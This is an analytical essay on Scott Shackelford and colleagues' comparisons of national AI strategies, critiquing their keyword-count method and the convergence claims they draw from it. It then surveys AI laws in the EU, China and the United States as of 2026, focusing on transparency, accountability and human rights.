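# Scott Shackelford and Co-authors on How Countries Govern AI

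## The authors, their question and their two main articles

Scott Shackelford is a professor of business law and ethics at Indiana University. He studies how governments respond to new digital technologies, and much of his work is on cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data against attack. By 2019 he and several colleagues were also writing about artificial intelligence (AI), and two of their articles compare how countries govern it or plan to. In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) looked at the United States, the European Union and China, with self-driving cars as their case. In *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?*, Shackelford, Asare and colleagues (2022) searched more than forty national AI strategies for principles the countries share.

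A national AI strategy is a document setting out a country's aims and plans for AI. Governments use these documents to announce research funding, worker training and new uses of AI in hospitals or public offices, and most strategies also include principles such as transparency or fairness. They usually aren't legally binding, so a company isn't fined for ignoring its country's strategy, and a citizen normally can't sue the government for dropping it. An obvious worry about the 2022 article is therefore that these documents may not show how a country will actually treat AI.

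### The authors

When the 2022 article appeared, Shackelford was executive director of the Ostrom Workshop, a research institute at Indiana University. He had held the post since February 2020, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *IU's Ostrom Workshop appoints new executive director* (2020). The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded the workshop in 1973. Elinor Ostrom, the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics, studied how people organise themselves to manage resources. The Kelley School of Business, where Shackelford teaches, presents his research as a continuation of hers, which is reasonable because both AI articles take their theory of governance from the Ostroms.

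In August 2025, Shackelford became associate vice president and vice chancellor for research at the university's Bloomington campus, as the Ostrom Workshop announced that month. His profile page at the Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research, *Scott Shackelford*, lists that post and his professorship but not the Ostrom directorship. He also ran the cybersecurity center from 2022 to 2025.

His four co-authors on the 2022 article all had ties to the same university. Isak Nti Asare helped direct a programme on cybersecurity and global policy at its school of international studies. Rachel Dockery, who had already written *Governing AI* with Shackelford, was a research fellow in cybersecurity and privacy law at the law school and ran the university's cybersecurity clinic. Anjanette Raymond, another business law professor, directed the Ostrom Workshop's programme on data and information governance.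 Alexandra Sergueeva had a master's degree in cybersecurity risk management. In keeping with these backgrounds in law, policy and security, the article is about what governments write down, with very little on the engineering of AI systems.

In 2021, Raymond and the legal scholar Kimberly Houser had argued that countries should stop thinking of AI as a race and treat it as a shared global good. Shackelford and colleagues take up that argument early in the 2022 article, and it helps explain why they looked for agreement between countries.

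### *Governing AI* and the idea of many centres

*Governing AI* circulated as a draft from late 2019, and the Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy published it in 2020. Shackelford and Dockery complain that regulators in American states, national governments and international bodies were all considering rules for AI with little idea how the rules of one could support the rules of another. They ask what to do about this, particularly among the leading AI powers. They answer that AI needs new forms of "nested governance", in which smaller jurisdictions make their own rules within a framework that larger ones provide, and that regulators can learn how to build them from research on polycentric governance.

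Polycentric governance is governance by many formally independent decision-making units that choose to take account of one another, through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. The definition comes from Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of Federalism* (1991). Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen quote it in full in their *Introduction* to a 2022 book on peace in cyberspace.

The fire departments of neighbouring towns are an everyday example. No town commands another, but each plans around the others. A town may decide not to buy a ladder truck if the town next door has one. The departments send engines across the boundary when a fire is too big for one crew, compete for the same recruits, and quarrel over who pays. A county board or a court settles these disputes.

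The second part of the definition matters most. A dozen towns whose fire chiefs never spoke to each other would satisfy the first part but would not form a polycentric system. Shackelford and Dockery described AI regulators in 2019 in a similar way, with plenty of independent units but hardly any building on what the others did. So at that point, "polycentric" was more a recommendation for AI governance than a description of it.

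Shackelford had made the same recommendation before. He was already applying the idea to cyber attacks in 2013, and the *Introduction* defines a positive "cyber peace" as a polycentric system that, among other things, respects human rights and spreads internet access. He and his co-authors are more careful about the idea in the 2022 article than his repeated use of it might suggest. They concede that a polycentric arrangement is not necessarily more robust or successful than other kinds, and they warn that separate efforts without coordination could end in gridlock and a chaotic splintering of the rules.

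### The black box article

The UCLA Journal of International Law and Foreign Affairs published the second article in 2022. By then, international bodies and private groups had produced several lists of principles for AI. Shackelford and colleagues wanted to know whether such principles were also appearing in national governments' plans, and where those plans agreed. They describe their study as the first to compare AI strategies and norm-building in this way.

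They studied more than forty strategies and ran a computer keyword count on twenty-seven of them. They left out regional documents, so the European Union, one of the three powers in *Governing AI*, appears in the later comparison only through its member states. They also left out countries that had an initiative but no published paper. Kenya's AI taskforce had not yet published its findings, and the United Arab Emirates had appointed the world's first minister for AI, but the authors could not find its policy document.

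The authors used content analysis, which draws inferences from texts by coding or counting what they contain. They searched the strategies for seven themes, which they call dimensions: transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fairness, human-centred design and public benefit. They then read the documents more closely to see what governments meant by these words. Their thesis is that "State practices are converging around certain AI principles", above all public benefit. Convergence here means that countries are becoming more alike, though it matters a good deal whether they are doing so in their words, their stated principles or the rules they enforce.

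The "black box" of the title is an AI system that turns inputs into outputs in a way nobody can readily see or explain. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to select claims for fraud inspection, and it selects the same woman three years in a row. The official at the counter does not know why. The company that sold the program may know but treat the workings as a trade secret. Or the company may not know either, because the program learned its rule from millions of past cases and the rule is too complicated for anyone to work out. In both cases, even if the program discriminates against people like her, the woman cannot show that it does.

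Accountability means being answerable for what an AI system does, through oversight beforehand and redress after harm. The authors' keywords for it include "oversight" and "audit", which concern how a system is designed and run, and "liability", "victim" and "compensation", which concern what happens after something has gone wrong. Opacity weakens both oversight and redress, because an inspector who cannot follow a system's reasoning has trouble deciding whether to approve it, and a court that cannot reconstruct a decision has trouble saying who should pay for the harm. People still have legal rights to privacy and equal treatment, but little means of enforcing them.

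Shackelford and colleagues used national strategies to investigate whether governments say they want the sort of principles that would keep AI systems in check, and whether they say so in similar terms. That is worth knowing, but the title asks a broader question, whether to trust a black box with human rights. The answer depends on how particular systems behave and on what people can do when a system fails them, so nobody could find it by reading national strategies. The two questions are easy to confuse, especially given the title.

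### The cybersecurity precedent

The approach came from Shackelford's earlier field, cybersecurity. In *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace?* (2016), Shackelford and Andraz Kastelic, then a doctoral student in law at Sheffield, compared the national cybersecurity strategies of thirty-four countries. The article appeared in the 2015 volume of a New York University law journal. They took every strategy available in English by September 2014 from lists kept by NATO and the European Union, and searched for keywords under three headings: protecting critical infrastructure (such as power grids and banks), fighting cybercrime, and governance.

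Shackelford and Kastelic reported what share of countries discussed each topic. On critical infrastructure, 56 per cent discussed sharing information about threats and good practice, 44 per cent discussed partnerships with private companies, and only 24 per cent discussed regulating the companies that run the infrastructure. They rightly called these percentages rough approximations at best. Their footnote for the 56 per cent figure lists eighteen countries, which would make it 53 per cent. They had also expected the twenty most wired countries to agree with each other more than the G20 group of large economies did, but reported that this was largely false.

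They hoped the exercise would lead to law. Treaties on cybersecurity were hard to negotiate, so they looked for areas of agreement from which norms could develop. A norm is a shared expectation about how a state should behave. It isn't binding like a treaty, but a government that accepts a norm and then breaks it will have to explain itself to the others. They suggested that such norms could become customary international law over time.

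Customary international law is unwritten law that arises when states act alike because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call what states do "state practice", and they count some official statements as part of it. Diplomatic immunity is a standard example of customary law. For centuries before a 1961 treaty put the modern rules in writing, governments refrained from arresting each other's ambassadors because they thought the law forbade it. Governments also regularly send condolences when a foreign head of state dies, but this doesn't create law because nobody considers it a legal duty.

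Shackelford and Kastelic cite a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, in which the International Court of Justice required practice to be "virtually uniform" before a new rule could count as custom. The most common theme in their survey, giving more responsibilities to existing government bodies, appeared in about two-thirds of the strategies. That falls well short of uniform, even if mentioning a measure in a strategy counts as practice.

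By their count, about a third of the countries did not mention crime in their cybersecurity strategies, including Sweden, Singapore and South Korea. Presumably these governments dealt with hacking in the criminal code and saw no need to repeat themselves. A strategy can therefore leave out things a state does routinely. It can also include promises the state never carries out.

In the 2022 article, Shackelford and colleagues treat AI strategies as a parallel to national cybersecurity strategies. They point out that governments began writing cybersecurity strategies in the early 2000s, that more than seventy states had one by April 2020, and that the rush to write AI strategies looks much the same. The earlier article reports how many countries mention a topic, while the later one mostly reports each theme's share of the counted words. As a precedent, the cybersecurity work shows only that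 such a comparison is feasible, not that the strategies changed anything. Shackelford and colleagues themselves write in 2022 that the effects of national cybersecurity strategies remain unclear.

### From strategies to human rights

Put together, the 2022 article rests on a chain of reasoning that its authors never set out in one place. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments state principles for AI in their national strategies.
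2. Where many governments state the same principles, their approaches are converging.
3. Convergence helps international norms to form, and may crystallise State practice and so, eventually, customary international law.
4. Such norms can protect human rights, including against AI systems that nobody can see into.

The first step is the safest, since anyone can check it against the documents. But Shackelford and colleagues themselves warn that a principle can be so broad that it means nothing. If every government supports fairness but none of them says what is fair or who decides, it is hard to say what they have agreed on.

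That difficulty also affects the second step. The authors write in their conclusion that the words and focus areas of the strategies were very similar, but in their abstract they claim that State practices are converging. The second claim needs evidence that governments with similar strategies also do similar things, and comparing the texts cannot provide that by itself.

The third step also needs the second element of custom, a belief that international law requires the practice. A government might put transparency into its strategy without that belief, because voters like it, a neighbouring country did the same, or a consultant drafted the text. The authors, however, mostly speak of opportunities for norms to develop and treat custom as a distant prospect. Norms can also matter without becoming law, but their effect then depends on whether governments and companies feel any pressure to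 live up to them.

The last step depends on which principles the countries share. Shackelford and colleagues found most agreement on public benefit, which includes better healthcare and less traffic. The woman at the benefits office would get more from an explanation of the decision and a way to appeal it. They also observe that human rights and personal autonomy are not part of the usual commercial model for AI, and that national strategies often don't account for this. If they are right, a norm would have to change what is profitable for companies, which would be hard to achieve with a sentence in a national strategy.

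## What the word counts show

The claim that countries are converging on principles for AI rests first on a word count, which Shackelford and colleagues call "a rough proxy" for what a strategy focuses on. They reason that a government concerned about privacy should use words like "privacy" and "consent" more often in its strategy. That is plausible, but the result depends heavily on which documents they included and which words they counted.

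### From documents to totals

The count covers only twenty-seven of the more than forty strategies that the authors studied. They used one document per country so that governments with more publications would not carry more weight. For the same reason, they excluded specialised texts on ethics, research or the future of work. They made an exception for a consultation paper from Canada's privacy commissioner, and Canada unsurprisingly ranked first for discussion of consumer privacy.

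The authors took their seven dimensions from earlier analyses of AI initiatives and listed keywords for each, 131 in total. A word parser searched the English version or official translation of each document and worked out each dimension's share. The authors then combined the counts from all the documents and divided them among the seven dimensions to get overall totals.

Most of the counted words concerned public benefit and accountability. Security, privacy, fairness, transparency and human-centred design trailed "by a wide margin". The authors also found that the space given to each dimension was broadly similar across countries, and they read this as convergence.

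Combining the documents gives long ones more influence. The shortest had 3,214 words and the longest 65,708, so if both used the keywords at the same rate, the longest would add about twenty times as many hits. This brings back much of the imbalance that the authors wanted to avoid by taking one document per country. Averaging the countries' percentages would have given each country the same weight.

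### What the keywords catch

The lists differ a good deal in length, and even more in how specific their words are.

| Dimension | Number of terms | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 20 | explainable, black box, open, trust |
| Accountability | 34 | liability, redress, law, framework, model |
| Security | 19 | cybersecurity, robust, safety |
| Privacy | 10 | consent, data protection, private |
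| Fairness | 24 | bias, discrimination, ethical, features |
| Human-centred design | 7 | human, augmented, psychology |
| Public benefit | 17 | welfare, healthcare, public, services, safety |

Accountability has almost five times as many terms as human-centred design, which gives it an advantage. But the number of terms can't fully explain the results, because fairness has more terms than public benefit and still ranked far below it. How common the words are probably matters more. Almost any policy document will contain "law", "framework", "public" and "services", and in a document about AI, "model" will often just mean a piece of software. The authors noticed this too, and write that the general accountability words often appeared "without substance".

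Researchers could check this by running the same word lists on national strategies for housing or transport, but the article reports no such comparison. If accountability and public benefit ranked highest there too, the result would reflect how governments write and show very little about AI.

Shackelford and colleagues acknowledge many of the false hits. "Private" mostly referred to the private sector. Japan ranked among the top three countries for human-centred design, but most of its hits came from "human resources". "Ethical" served as a catch-all, and they concede that it left fairness overrepresented. They tried to exclude "social security" and "job security" from the security count, and they dropped "responsible AI" from the transparency list. Yet they kept "economy" under public benefit, even though they found that many of the passages concerned only the business side of AI. The lists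 also miss relevant passages. The public benefit list leaves out "agriculture" and "transportation", two subjects that came up often, and "healthcare" doesn't catch countries that wrote "health" instead.

These choices can change the ranking. An invented country's strategy might contain 150 keyword hits for public benefit and 120 for accountability. If 60 of the public benefit hits come from the phrase "public sector", which the authors call only tangentially related to public benefit, removing them puts accountability ahead, 120 to 90. If 45 of the accountability hits are the word "model" used to mean software, removing those too puts public benefit back ahead, 90 to 75.

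| Invented country | Public benefit | Accountability | Other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hits | 150 (38%) | 120 (30%) | 130 (33%) | 400 |
| Without "public sector" | 90 (26%) | 120 (35%) | 130 (38%) | 340 |
| Also without "model" | 90 (31%) | 75 (25%) | 130 (44%) | 295 |

The government's views don't change from the first row to the last. Real strategies may be less sensitive than this, but nobody can tell without reading the hits in context.

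The article is also confusing about which keyword was the most common. The authors name "security" in the discussion of security, "public" under public benefit, and "human", with more than 500 uses, under human-centred design. Most likely, "security" and "public" were each the most common word on their own list, and "human" was the most common overall, since the authors specifically say that it led across all the dimensions. That reading removes the contradiction, but it isn't the literal meaning of the sentences about "security" and "public".

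No dimension counts human rights separately, which is a more serious gap given the article's title. The authors use "human" to track both human-centred design and human rights, so a promise to protect human rights scores the same single hit as a mention of human resources. They could easily have counted the whole phrase "human rights". Global Partners Digital (2021), an organisation that works on human rights and technology, had already published a review of national AI strategies with a tool for assessing them on human rights. One of the review's recommendations was that strategies set out how people can complain and obtain a remedy when AI violates their rights.

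The authors did publish their word lists so that others could repeat the exercise with different words or newer documents. They also supplemented the count with close reading, which is how they caught many of these problems. They quote the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who says content analysis should yield "replicable and valid inferences". Their count is fairly replicable, since a second team with the same documents and lists should get much the same numbers. Its validity is weaker because it counts mentions of the private sector as mentions of privacy.

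### From similar words to State practice

Even a perfect count would not show what similar wording means. Countries can give a subject similar amounts of space and still disagree about what to do, as the authors' own findings on privacy show. They report that countries used the privacy keywords to a generally equal degree, with some notable outliers, but that privacy is probably the dimension on which countries differ most in implementation.

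Similar texts can also come about in several ways. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of their AI systems, distinguishes some of them. Governments may copy one another, face the same administrative problems, draw on norms that are already widespread, or have only a limited vocabulary for describing AI. The word count can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the countries also belong to the EU, which has its own AI strategy, so similarities between their documents aren't independent evidence of a worldwide trend.

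The authors' claim about state practice also faces a legal difficulty. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets out conclusions by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, on what counts as practice. Official statements can count, so a strategy that a government has adopted may well qualify. But the conduct has to be the state's own. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains that what companies and private groups do matters only indirectly, for example when states endorse it or react to it.

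Some of the texts that Shackelford and colleagues treat as national policy don't clearly meet that condition. For New Zealand they use *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by the AI Forum of New Zealand, which brings together business, academia and government. The country's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) helped pay for the research, according to Pilcher's *Can NZ catch the AI Express?* (2018), but that doesn't commit the government to the report's contents. The report said that New Zealand needed a national AI strategy, as InfrastructureNews' *National AI strategy urgently needed, major report insists* (2018) recounts. The government released its first one seven years later, according to MBIE's *Artificial Intelligence strategy and business guidance now available* (2025). Shackelford and colleagues also credit New Zealand with three rules for regulating AI that,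 by their own footnote, come from a New York Times opinion piece.

The Mexican document is a 2018 white paper, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, by the consultancy Oxford Insights and the Mexican organisation C Minds. Malta Business Weekly reported that the British embassy commissioned it, while Apolitical, a website for public servants, names both the Mexican and British governments. Mexico's involvement makes the paper more than outside advice, but as its title suggests, it was a step towards a strategy. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, later wrote that Mexico still had no national strategy and that efforts to develop one had stalled.

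Removing these two countries might barely change the totals. Taking one document per country is a more general problem. It makes sense for a word count, but the conclusions on customary law require all of a state's available practice to be assessed as a whole, including its laws, its court decisions and what its officials do. If a government promises transparency in its strategy while its benefits office refuses to explain why it keeps investigating the same woman, both are part of the state's practice.

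The Commission adds that conduct is more likely to reflect a sense of legal obligation when it burdens a state or goes against its interests. Governments already want better hospitals and less traffic, and they give up little by saying so. Public benefit, where the authors found the most agreement, is therefore a poor candidate for a new rule of customary law. A promise to disclose how the police use AI would be better evidence of a sense of obligation, if governments kept it when disclosure was embarrassing.

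Shackelford and colleagues say their findings should serve merely as a starting point for broader discussions, and the count is good enough for that. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over AI, similarly concludes that the studies of national strategies it covers are informative about what institutions hope to do, but that showing what happens in practice takes further evidence.

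### Stronger comparisons since 2022

Researchers have since used methods that avoid some of these problems. In a topic model, for example, software groups words that tend to occur together, so nobody has to choose keywords in advance. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) cites a study that used topic models to compare AI policies from China, the EU and the United States and found significant differences in their priorities. *Governing AI* covers the same three powers, which matter more than most for any worldwide convergence.

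Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, compared the strategies of Arab Gulf states. They coded the texts with a codebook fixed in advance and checked their translations from Arabic by translating them back. They also gave more weight to words that appear in few of the documents. By their formula, a word found in all of six strategies would keep its ordinary score, while a word found in only one would have its score multiplied by six. This would reduce the relative weight of words like "framework" and "public". The weighting is useful for finding what sets a country apart, but less useful for measuring convergence, because it also reduces the relative weight of any principle that all the countries share.

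Keyword counts can still be useful if researchers check them against something else. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compared keyword results with topic models, measures of similarity in meaning and tests of several language models. The methods gave consistent results on which priorities AI policy documents emphasise. This supports using keywords in general, though not the particular lists from 2022.

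*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) comes closest to a better version of the 2022 study. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 countries with a national AI strategy and analysed 74 strategies available in English, counting updated versions separately. They read the documents to build a list of themes, then read them again and marked each theme as present or absent, keeping the passage that justified each mark. The phrase "private sector" therefore doesn't count as a mention of privacy, and a long document can't outweigh a short one by repeating a word. But a single sentence on a subject counts as much as a whole chapter.

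Faveri and Bhasin find "divergence within convergence", meaning that governments share broad aims but differ on how to carry them out. Of the 74 strategies, 71 support national AI research and 68 endorse the ethical use of AI. But fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. These low counts fit poorly with the 2022 totals, where accountability ranked second, although the categories differ. Perhaps many strategies use the words "law" and "framework" but propose few rules.

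They also define convergence as movement towards similarity over time, which the 2022 count could not measure because it had only one document per country. They report that convergence sped up after 2020. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the strategies overlap, because their set contains three strategies from 2017 and eighteen from 2019. They admit that plotting raw totals by year can mislead. Only 23 of the 74 strategies included human rights among their goals, a figure that doesn't depend on the trend over time.

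## What the strategies say about rights, accountability and opaque systems

The 2022 article's close reading of the strategies is more useful than its count of the words in them, because it covers what governments propose to do. Their proposals on opaque systems, accountability and rights differ far more than the word totals suggest.

### Opening the black box

A government worried about opaque systems can ask for disclosure of how they work, or for the reasons behind particular decisions. Uruguay's digital government strategy mainly calls for disclosure. Public bodies should publish the algorithms and training data behind their AI systems, along with the tests they ran, and disclose every process that uses AI. Norway's government promised transparency requirements for new public systems that include AI.

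India's strategy comes from NITI Aayog, a government policy think tank, which preferred "explainability" to publishing code. It argued that few customers are AI experts and that disclosing code may let people game the system.

For the woman at the benefits office, India has the better argument. She would learn nothing from a file of several million numbers, but if the office told her that the program flags people who move house often, she might discover that her records had been mixed up with her sister's. Disclosure is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the program flags people like her too often, because explanations of single decisions won't reveal the pattern. A country probably needs both explanations and disclosure. Either is hard to get when a private supplier owns the software, and Shackelford and colleagues see this tension particularly in countries that mostly buy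 AI from others.

Finland's government noted that nobody had yet specified what transparency and trustworthiness mean in practice. The US government wrote that many existing systems lacked transparency because of unsolved technical problems.

Shackelford and his co-authors accept that "a certain level of opacity is inevitable" in machine learning, but they could have developed the point further. If some opacity is unavoidable, protecting rights requires testing, officials who can overrule the program, and a way to reverse bad decisions, as well as transparency.

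### Who answers for the harm

Shackelford and colleagues find that governments agree AI needs a framework of responsibility but do not agree on how to achieve it or who should be liable. China's 2017 plan proposes two-tier supervision of AI from design to use, with tougher action against data abuse. Denmark planned a working group to apply existing law to AI and look for gaps. Russia wanted a flexible regulatory system by 2030.

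India's proposal, which the authors discuss under security, is the most specific about companies. Under its negligence standard, a company would be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Its safe harbours would protect companies that took the precautions of monitoring, testing and improving their products.

This gives companies a good reason to test. But if the supplier of the benefits program tested it properly and it still singled out the wrong woman, the supplier may owe her nothing, leaving her to bear the loss. Even if the supplier was careless, she may be unable to prove it, because the evidence is inside an opaque system.

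Self-driving cars raise the same problem, since the owner, the software company and the manufacturer can each blame the others after a crash. Here the authors cite the three rules they mistakenly credit to New Zealand. Oren Etzioni published them in 2017, when he ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. He proposed that an AI system should obey every law that applies to its human operator, disclose that it isn't human, and keep or share confidential information only with the source's explicit approval. The first rule doesn't settle which human should answer for a crash.

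### Which rights, and against whom

Few of the strategies discuss human rights at any length. Austria's advisory council on robotics and AI wanted AI to respect fundamental human rights, including dignity, privacy and social rights. Italy's white paper treats certain rights as inalienable. Shackelford and his co-authors found that countries which discuss human-centred design tend to cover the same topics, "though not generally on human rights". They add that leaving rights out of a strategy doesn't mean a government objects to them.

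Countries differ more sharply on privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner calls it a fundamental human right. Finland planned a law to make data available to businesses, and Russia's strategy omits privacy rights. Shackelford and his co-authors report that China and the United States mention privacy in passing and give it limited legal protection. Their description of China was already out of date when the article appeared, because a national Personal Information Protection Law had taken effect in November 2021.

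Shackelford and his co-authors also list four Canadian proposals, including a public complaints system and a "robust appeal process" for people who feel an AI system has wrongly assessed them. This is close to what the woman at the benefits office needs. But their footnote cites a 2019 report by two research institutes, so it isn't clear that the Canadian government had promised any of the four.

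China, Singapore and South Korea wanted to use AI to make the public safer. China planned biometric identification for the police, and Singapore aimed for fully automated border clearance. France and Canada warned that such uses could lead to mass surveillance and erode personal autonomy. Shackelford and his co-authors attribute the difference to cultural attitudes towards collective security and individual privacy, but their own evidence fits this explanation poorly. They report that the United States and Britain also emphasise national security, and that South Korea has some of the strictest privacy law of any country they surveyed.

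The strategies also connect public benefit to rights, with AI in hospitals promoting the right to health and farm robots promoting the right to food. This is true only in a loose sense, because a right gives a person a claim against someone. A patient can't demand a diagnosis from a hospital just because a government predicted in its strategy that AI would improve healthcare.

### The American strategy

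Shackelford and his co-authors give the United States the most attention. They trace its strategy to three White House reports from 2016, under President Obama. One surveyed AI's uses and regulation and made more than twenty recommendations. Another covered jobs and the economy. The third was a research plan that became the core of later policy, and its seven priorities included the safety of AI systems and their ethical, legal and social implications.

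The Trump administration kept most of the research plan but placed more emphasis on private companies. In 2018 it promised to open government data to them and remove regulatory barriers. An executive order launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019, and an updated research plan added public-private partnerships as an eighth priority. The order provided no new funding, though the president's next budget included nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research. Shackelford and colleagues conclude that the strategy lacked a clear timeline, measurable milestones and sufficient funding.

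The Department of Defense published its own strategy the day after the order, and one of its four focus areas was leadership in military ethics and AI safety. Shackelford and his co-authors write that human rights are "not discussed anywhere" in the defence documents and initiatives they reviewed. That is slightly too strong, because the department does mention human rights in the published summary of its strategy, but in a complaint about Chinese and Russian military AI.

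Shackelford and his co-authors promise to return to this omission but never really do. When they list the study's limits, they write that they did not discuss AI in defence. This leaves a large gap in an article about human rights, because a person has little chance of getting an explanation from an army or an intelligence agency.

### Does the article answer its title?

Shackelford and colleagues never say whether we should trust a black box to safeguard human rights, but their findings suggest we shouldn't, at least on the basis of national strategies. Governments rarely explained how they would measure fairness, disagreed about liability, and had no comprehensive national framework in force.

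The authors' criticisms of the strategies are more helpful than their claims about convergence. They complain, for example, that the principles are vague, but their own discussion of fairness has the same problem. They first define a fair algorithm as one whose results are independent of traits such as gender. Later they describe a lending program that wrongly disadvantages women and suggest that deliberately raising women's scores could make it fairer.

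Definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose the benefits program checks two groups of 100 people, and more people in group A have errors in their claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 50 | 20 |
| Claims the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged claims that do have errors | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People with correct claims whom it flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

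The supplier can call this fair, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the program catches 80 per cent of the faulty claims in each. But a person in group A who did nothing wrong is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in the other group. The program also doesn't meet the authors' first definition, since it flags half of one group and a fifth of the other. Better engineering won't necessarily help. As long as the groups differ in their share of faulty claims and the program wrongly flags anyone, it can't equalise the reliability of flags, the detection rate and the false alarm rate together. Somebody has to choose which of these to equalise, and a government that only promises fairness leaves that choice open.

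They also criticize the strategies for overlooking the commercial model behind AI, in which companies profit from clicks and constant growth. They add that some people would call this a market failure.

The criticism fits social media and advertising better than it fits the benefits office, where the government is the customer and can refuse to buy a program that comes without explanations. Shackelford and his co-authors also overlook some of their own examples. India's proposed safe harbours and China's threats of discipline are attempts to change what companies find worthwhile. Still, a government that hopes AI companies will make its country rich has a reason not to press them too hard.

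### A lawyer's reading of the same field

In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2022), Lane, an international lawyer at the University of Groningen, examined 99 laws, guidelines, strategies and company codes to see whether they made clear what human rights law requires of states and businesses. Lane argues that victims can hardly hold a company to account if nobody knows what it is responsible for.

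Lane found that many initiatives mention human rights but few set concrete standards, especially for businesses. Norway's strategy, for example, repeatedly commits to human rights but encourages companies to write their own standards. The binding rules dealt almost entirely with privacy and data protection, with the EU's proposed AI Act as the main exception. The rules largely left out the rights to food, education and health, which Shackelford and colleagues had connected to public benefit.

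Lane sees some value in ethics documents, because some gave more practical detail than human rights law does on matters such as audits and who in an organisation is responsible. Denmark turned some of this into law. Since 2021, partly on the advice of an expert group on data ethics, it has required large companies to publish their data ethics policy or explain why they have none. The duty is modest, since a company can comply without having a policy, but it is legally binding.

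### What the law requires in 2026

The authors' finding that no country had a comprehensive framework no longer holds. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act, which covers 27 countries, has applied in stages since 2025. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

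| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026; marking duties for older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

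The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. As passed in 2024, the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee, override and stop them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. These duties are much firmer than anything in the strategies, but they don't apply yet.

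Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording of another right in the Act, the right to an explanation. A person can ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The woman would therefore have to argue that being selected for inspection counts as such a decision, even if she keeps her benefits.

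She may not be able to use this right today. Article 86 has the general start date of August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those start in December 2027. Until then she would have to rely mainly on other law, including EU data protection law, which already lets people contest some fully automated decisions.

The Act is weaker on redress. Anyone who thinks somebody has broken it can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains. A complaint may lead the authority to investigate the product, but it doesn't bring compensation or reverse the decision. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

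The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Someone who wants stronger protection could also object to the delay, because public bodies will keep using high-risk systems in the meantime.

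China has no single AI act, but it has more binding rules than its 2017 plan suggests. Xiaotong Sun describes them in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Since 2022 the government has regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI separately, and it requires providers of some services to file their algorithms with regulators. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation. In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline on AI ethics. Under it, organisations working on AI set up ethics committees, and some high-risk projects must pass an expert review that government departments organise.

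The 2021 data protection law is more useful to individuals. Under Article 24, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. If an organisation's handling of personal data causes harm, Article 69 makes it pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. This works better for opaque systems than India's proposal, because the side that can inspect the system has to produce the evidence. But the law also lets state bodies process people's data without telling them if giving notice would impede official duties, so a citizen may never learn that there is something to challenge.

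The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and in March 2026 the White House advised against creating a new AI regulator. But in an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for their own "high-impact" AI, including testing, human oversight and, where appropriate, human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements, and the memo doesn't give the public a right to sue.

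Older American law sometimes does more. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not a program made the decision. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1970, welfare recipients have had a constitutional right to a hearing before the government cuts off their payments. An American in the woman's position could use that hearing to contest the loss of her benefits, but probably not to stop the inspections.

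Sun sees the three powers converging on transparency and on stricter treatment of riskier uses. This is truer of the EU and China when it comes to enforceable duties, because the University of Turku analysis relies largely on state measures and White House policy for the United States. The overlap is clearest in labelling. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's transparency duties began to apply in August 2026. The EU and the United States also partly agree on sexual images made without consent. The EU added a ban on AI systems for making them, and Congress made publishing them a crime in 2025.

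The three legal systems overlap less on individual decisions. All three give some people a right to reasons for such decisions, but the American right depends on the sector, and people may not be able to use the new European right until late 2027. The systems differ even more on who must prove fault and what a victim can recover.

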